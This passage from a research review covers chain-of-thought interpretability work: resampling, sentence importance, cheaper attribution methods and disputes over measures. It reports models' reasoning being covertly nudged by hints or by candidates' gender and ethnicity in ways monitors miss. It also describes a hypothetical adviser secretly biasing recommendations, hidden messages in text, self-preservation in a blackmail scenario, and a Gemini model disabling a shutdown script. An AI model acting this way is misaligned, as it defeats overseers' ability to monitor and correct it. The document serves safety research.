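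Other evidence connects the bias to the hint more directly. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, which suggests the model was less likely to reconsider. The July post also mentions that the sentences that most increased the rate of hinted answers tended to be the ones the hint had made more likely.

The authors found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They kept each résumé the same except for the name, which they changed to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. The model hardly ever mentioned these characteristics as a reason, but they affected which points it raised. Points it raised more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a statistical model, the choice of sentences in the written reasoning accounted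 for an average of 77.5% of the effect of gender and ethnicity on the decision, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

### What nudging means for anchors and for monitoring

A search for anchors that considers only the highest-scoring sentences can miss an influence spread over many sentences. Suppose that 30 sentences together raise the chance of the hinted answer from 10% to 90%, each multiplying the odds by the same amount. No single sentence would shift that chance by more than four percentage points compared with a neutral replacement, or have a counterfactual importance above about 0.003.

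These scores are as low as the ones that led Macar and colleagues to call self-preservation negligible. Their stricter measure partly guards against underestimating an idea's effect, since it also removes later restatements of that idea. It would still miss many differently worded sentences that each had a small effect.

The two papers are compatible, since a trace can have both a few turning points and a slight bias in every choice, and the experiments used different kinds of problems. But the debugging advice in the first post works best when a trace went wrong at a particular step, and a user may not know in advance whether it did.

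Nudging also makes deception harder to detect. A monitor that looks for false statements may find none, because each sentence can be true or at least defensible while the selection of sentences is biased. In informal tests, the authors asked other models to find the flaw in hinted reasoning. Smaller models consistently found no problem. Frontier models often agreed with the flawed reasoning too, even though they could easily answer the question on their own. A simple classifier that only counted words distinguished hinted from unhinted traces with 65–75% accuracy, so nudging leaves statistical signs, but the classifier is too inaccurate to judge a single trace.

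The July post gives a reason not to be too alarmed. To nudge its own reasoning towards a hidden goal, a model must recognise within a single forward pass that a sentence serves the goal. If it used the chain of thought to work this out, a monitor could read that reasoning. The authors conclude that silent nudges could produce some harmful advice but would not support complex scheming. They give the example of an AI adviser that secretly wants to provoke conflicts and slightly biases many separate policy recommendations. The argument is plausible, but the safety it provides depends on how much a model can do in one pass, which could increase as models improve. They also acknowledge that a model might hide messages in its text or write reasoning that serves two purposes at once.

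### Mechanisms, cost and scope

The later work adds least to the third implication, because the experiments in *Thought Branches* examine only what the model writes. The 2026 slides include the claim that methods based on outputs and methods based on the network's internals "converge on same sentences". The evidence comes from *Thought Anchors*, where the correlations were about 0.2, so "converge" is too strong.

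Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of compute it requires. For now it suits offline analysis better than live monitoring, though they expect that carefully choosing which positions to resample could greatly reduce the compute needed. They present the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that their experiments mostly concern specific prompts. The self-preservation result, for instance, comes from one blackmail scenario, and they did not test whether it holds in other situations where a model faces shutdown.

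The slides end with the warning that "this interpretability window may close soon". In the July post, the authors had already endorsed the view that readable chains of thought are a fragile opportunity for AI safety. Resampling depends on models doing much of their reasoning in text. If future models did more of it within a single forward pass, or if training led them to write reasoning that merely looks good, researchers could still calculate the same scores, but these would account for less of what determines the answer.

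## How have Neel Nanda and other researchers received the work?

Nanda has promoted the work warmly, but he supervised it, so he is not an independent judge. Other researchers have mostly built on it, and several have looked for ways to estimate which steps matter with less compute. Their results support the idea that some steps matter far more than others, but often differ from *Thought Anchors* on which kinds of step those are.

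### Nanda on reasoning models

On 26 June 2025, three days after the paper appeared, Nanda wrote on X that he was "very excited" about a form of mechanistic interpretability for chains of thought. He urged researchers to go beyond reading a trace by studying attention, intervening on the steps and, "crucially", resampling to see what other chains of thought the model could have written.

In December 2025, the interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind listed *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* among the supervised projects it was excited about. The team called the study of reasoning models extremely neglected and used an imagined trace to explain why it is hard. In the example, a model spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach to a math problem, writes "Wait, I'm not too sure about that", checks its work and switches to another approach. Forty sentences later, it reaches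 the right answer, which it then checks and repeats.

The forward pass that writes the final answer probably just copies it from earlier in the trace, so studying that pass explains little. If the model solved the problem on its second approach, the hard part might have been carrying out that approach, thinking of it, or noticing that the first had failed. Standard techniques don't identify which pass to study.

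The team suggested using resampling to choose which reasoning steps to study. This means comparing how often the model reaches the right answer from just before a sentence and from just after it, then studying the most important steps with standard tools. But the team admitted that it did not yet know how to reverse-engineer the computation in its own example.

### Pragmatic interpretability

The same month, the team announced that it had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers pick a problem that matters for safety and find a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress on that problem. Nanda's views were already moving in this direction when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025.

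In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, Nanda attributed the change partly to the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable parts. The team spent the first half of 2024 improving a score for how well the technique reconstructed a model. Nanda doubts they learned much until they started asking what the autoencoders could be used for.

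Bogdan and Macar gave feedback on the announcement, but there is no sign that *Thought Anchors* caused the change. Nanda doesn't mention the paper in his talk, and the companion post cites it only as promising work on reasoning models.

"Thought Anchors" is unfinished by the team's own standard, because it measures importance in detail without showing that the scores help anyone do a practical task better. The team also investigated a Gemini model that sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. The model then always complied. Resampling has to work better than reading the chain of thought and rewording the prompt to justify the computation it requires.

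A commenter on the announcement objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The objection has some merit for research on reasoning traces, where researchers still disagree about what to measure.

The team replies that it welcomes exploration in promising settings, including reasoning models. It asks only that researchers check after a couple of weeks whether their findings help with some objective task, and it agrees that part of the field should pursue basic science anyway. That seems reasonable here, if suitable tasks exist.

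Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, including Nanda, released nine tasks for testing methods of interpreting chains of thought in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. They chose tasks on which GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, performed poorly when it monitored chains of thought unlike its examples. Classifiers that used activations or word frequencies often did better, although no method was best on every task. Researchers could use these tasks to test whether sentence-level importance is useful.

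### Cheaper ways to find important steps

Resampling a single trace takes thousands of rollouts, so several groups have tried to predict a sentence's importance from the model's activations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports success and argues that this suggests importance is a property of the model's computation, not an artefact of how researchers measure it. The result is only weak support for that claim, because activations also reveal whether a sentence is a plan or a calculation. Plans score higher on average, so a classifier could do fairly well just by recognising them.

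Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They studied five reasoning models on mathematics problems and counted a step as important if the model could not reach the correct answer without it. Classifiers trained on activations separated important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, reached at most 60%. The signal in the activations was largely unrelated to a step's type, length or position, and was present before the model wrote any later steps.

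They also deleted as many steps as they could from each trace while still getting the right answer from it. When Gemini chose the order of deletion, 31–43% of the steps remained. This was worse than a random order, which left 22–33%. An order based on the model's internal signals left 18–31% and did better than the random order in nine of ten comparisons.

But these classifiers may not find the sentences that resampling would. Nikankin and colleagues test a shortened trace by making the model answer immediately. In *Thought Anchors*, forcing an early answer favoured calculations over plans.

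They also suggest that methods which encode steps in isolation might miss signals of importance, and they count *Thought Anchors* among these methods. Their own classifiers lost 10–20% in accuracy without the preceding text. The criticism applies to the filter that compares a sentence with its replacement, since the embedding model receives only those two sentences, but not to the rollouts, which all start from the full text up to that point.

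Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose an alternative to attention suppression. Their method, AttriCoT, works as follows:

1. Delete one sentence, or another chosen unit, from the prompt or the trace.
2. Run the model once over the remaining text, and record how much less likely each later unit has become.
3. Repeat for every unit, then fit a linear model that gives each pair of units an importance score.

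AttriCoT needs about one forward pass per unit, while resampling needs 100 full rollouts per sentence. Attention suppression uses about as little compute as AttriCoT, so AttriCoT saves compute only compared with resampling.

To compare methods, Wei and colleagues deleted the units each method ranked highest and measured how much less likely the later text became. Across four models and five sets of questions, AttriCoT beat suppression in 19 of 20 comparisons, by as much as 21%. The test favours AttriCoT, which also calculates its scores by deleting units and measuring the drop in probability. On a set of logic puzzles, the two methods were nearly equal.

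They also noticed that the released code for *Thought Anchors* leaves out the logarithm that the paper describes in its suppression measure. The measure performed better without it.

AttriCoT looks like a good substitute for suppression, but not for resampling. It only scores text the model has already written, so it can't show how the trace might have continued differently.

*Global CoT analysis* describes *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* as studies of a single trace and its resamples, and proposes looking for patterns across many traces. It divides the traces into short fragments and groups similar ones by meaning or by the algorithmic step they perform. This could show whether a turning point in one trace is common in others.

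### Tests on legal cases, attention heads and single tokens

The broadest outside test is a five-day training project in which JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the paper's methods to invented criminal cases. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model decide whether each defendant was guilty, then resampled its reasoning on 18 cases where its verdict varied, with 100 rollouts each. Some sentences strongly influenced the verdict, but these generally recalled facts rather than stating plans or expressing doubt.

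They suspect that the task explains the difference, since a judge mostly has to weigh evidence. That is plausible, but the models also wrote so many factual sentences that most of the influential sentences could be facts even if facts were no more influential on average than plans.

The correlation between the attention a sentence received and its influence on the verdict was 0.23. The project's researchers contrast their results with the "high correlations" in *Thought Anchors*, but those correlations were also only about 0.2, so the two studies roughly agree on this point.

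JeaniceK and colleagues also found receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in the later layers. They call this consistent with the original findings, although Bogdan and colleagues had found the heads concentrated in later layers in their Qwen model, not in the Llama model.

Their version of the suppression experiment linked sentences far apart in the trace. In one case, sentence 3 strongly affected sentence 19, but both sentences contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". The authors warn that repeated wording may explain such links, and also the leading-zeros link in the base-16 trace.

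In another test, posted on LessWrong, a researcher switched off 20 receiver heads and measured how sentences' counterfactual importance changed. Scores for planning sentences roughly doubled and scores for calculations fell, while switching off 20 random heads lowered scores for nearly every type of sentence. The experiment used one mathematics problem and only 12 rollouts, so the differences could easily be noise. Switching off receiver heads in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, had no significant effect. Macar commented on an earlier draft, so the test wasn't entirely independent of the original team.

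A third LessWrong author resampled a reasoning model's traces at every token, 20 times each. In an anatomy question, the model's chance of answering correctly rose from about 30% to about 80% as it wrote "anterior and lateral to this muscle". The word "anterior" had a probability of only 14%. In another trace, the turning point came when the model named "Option H", before it had done much reasoning. The author picked these examples by hand and draws no firm conclusions, but they show that a single unlikely word can still change the outcome in a reasoning model. Bogdan and colleagues had suspected that reasoning models would be less sensitive to such words.

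*NEMI 2025 Notes* (2025), a researcher's account of a workshop presentation, reports that chains of thought depend strongly on punctuation. In one trace analysed on the same website, the model was two calculations from the right answer when it wrote an ellipsis, after which many rollouts never finished. Comparing sentences by meaning could miss forks like this one and the one at GPT-3.5's parenthesis.

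Nobody appears to have published a direct argument against using sentences as the unit of analysis, or a comparison of sentences with other units on the same traces. Nobody appears to have repeated the original mathematics experiment and failed to get its result, either. The legal project comes close, but it changed both the task and the model.

### A dispute about the measure

Du, Hoyle and colleagues make the most detailed criticism in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). They object that KL divergence ignores the direction of a shift and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it.

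As an invented example, suppose the right answer is "12", and the model gives it in half of all rollouts both with and without a certain sentence. Without the sentence, 40% of rollouts give "15" and 10% give "18"; with it, those two percentages are swapped. The KL divergence is about 0.42, so the sentence looks important, but it doesn't change the chance of a correct answer.

They also raise a problem that the original paper acknowledges, that some sentences have few usable replacements. Their preferred measure comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called advantage:

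$$A(s,a) = P(\text{answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{answer} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and the trace so far, $a$ is the next step, and "answer" can mean the correct answer or the model's original answer. This is close to the comparison Nanda's team recommended in December 2025.

Advantage can also miss necessary steps. If a model can reliably work out a necessary intermediate result, writing it down doesn't change the expected outcome, so the step scores zero. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know which steps changed the model's prospects. Counterfactual importance is meant to capture what would happen if the model wrote something different, which is a separate and legitimate question. Advantage seems the better choice for debugging, where the user wants to know what helped or hurt.

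They used 50 rollouts at each step to estimate its effect on the chance of the original answer, and called a step consequential if it very probably changed that chance by more than 10 percentage points. In a small Qwen model, about 2% of steps in the test data qualified with reasoning mode off, and a smaller share did with it on. This supports the claim that most steps have little influence.

Du and colleagues' results on types of step agree less well with *Thought Anchors*. In correct answers from the reasoning version, the steps that most often mattered were expressions of uncertainty, as *Thought Anchors* would predict, and calculations, which scored low in that paper. The results may differ because Du and colleagues didn't use the similarity filter, which may bias *Thought Anchors* against calculations. But they also used a smaller model, split traces at blank lines instead of into sentences,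 and counted how often steps passed a threshold instead of averaging scores, so the filter may not be responsible.

A step's type is a poor guide to its importance. In one geometry trace, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance that it would reach its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. Both sentences express doubt, and a reader would struggle to tell which one mattered.

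The best language model that Du and colleagues tested without special training also did poorly, scoring about one-ninth of the maximum that noise in the data allowed. Training helped with incorrect answers, where the models reached about half of that maximum, but on correct answers they reached only 10–20% of it. These results support Bogdan and Macar's warning that people reading a trace will often miss its most important sentences, and suggest that labelling sentences by type can't replace resampling.

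Another result complicates the idea that a few sentences decide the answer. When the reasoning model gave a wrong answer, that answer had usually become more likely gradually (59% of cases). A single step accounted for at least half of the rise in only 24% of cases. By contrast, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer in one step, well before they stop reasoning. They measured the probability of each answer at the end of each step, without sampling the rest of the trace. A model could therefore settle suddenly by their measure even if its chance of eventually reaching that answer had been changing for some time.

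Du and colleagues also tested hints, using 100 moral dilemmas. The share of reasoning traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with a hint in the prompt, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The hint had largely determined the answer before the reasoning began, so few steps changed it when resampled.
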